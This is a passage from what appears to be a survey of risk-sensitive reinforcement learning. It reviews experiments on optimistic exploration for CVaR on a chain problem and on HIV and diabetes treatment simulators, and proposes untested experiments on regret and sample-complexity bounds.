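Keramati and colleagues test optimistic exploration for CVaR at τ = 0.25 on problems closer to an application. Their algorithm has no finite-sample guarantee and searches only stationary policies, which can be suboptimal. One problem is a chain of 25 machine states where one of the two actions ends the episode. A learner that picks actions at random reaches the last state about once in 17 million episodes, so this problem tests exploration. The optimistic algorithm approaches the best CVaR much faster than a version that explores by occasionally taking random actions.

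They also use simulators of HIV and type 1 diabetes treatment. For diabetes, they tune the algorithms on one simulated patient and test them on three others. Averaged over 10 runs, the share of episodes with dangerously high or low blood glucose during learning falls from 11.2% to 4.2% for one patient, 2.3% to 1.4% for another and 3.3% to 1.7% for the third. The 95% intervals just touch for the second patient. The improvement comes from faster learning, since the algorithm isn't designed to avoid bad episodes while it explores.

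### Predictions without a test

None of the six studies measures the √(SAK/τ) regret of CVaR-UCBVI. Published claims conflict on whether the sample complexity of recursive CVaR with a simulator grows as 1/τ or 1/τ², and no experiment tests this. Deng and colleagues' waiting-state problem would suit such a test if the experimenter adjusted the probability of staying for each τ. At γ = 0.9 and an accuracy of 1, their lower bound is few enough samples to simulate on an ordinary computer, even at τ = 0.001.

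Testing the entropic exponents requires a problem whose rare event becomes rarer as |β| grows. The two-outcome problem from the lower bounds has this property, and an experiment on it at β = −1, H = 10 and ε = 0.1 would fit within the 10 million episodes that Essakine and Vernade allow in their regret runs.
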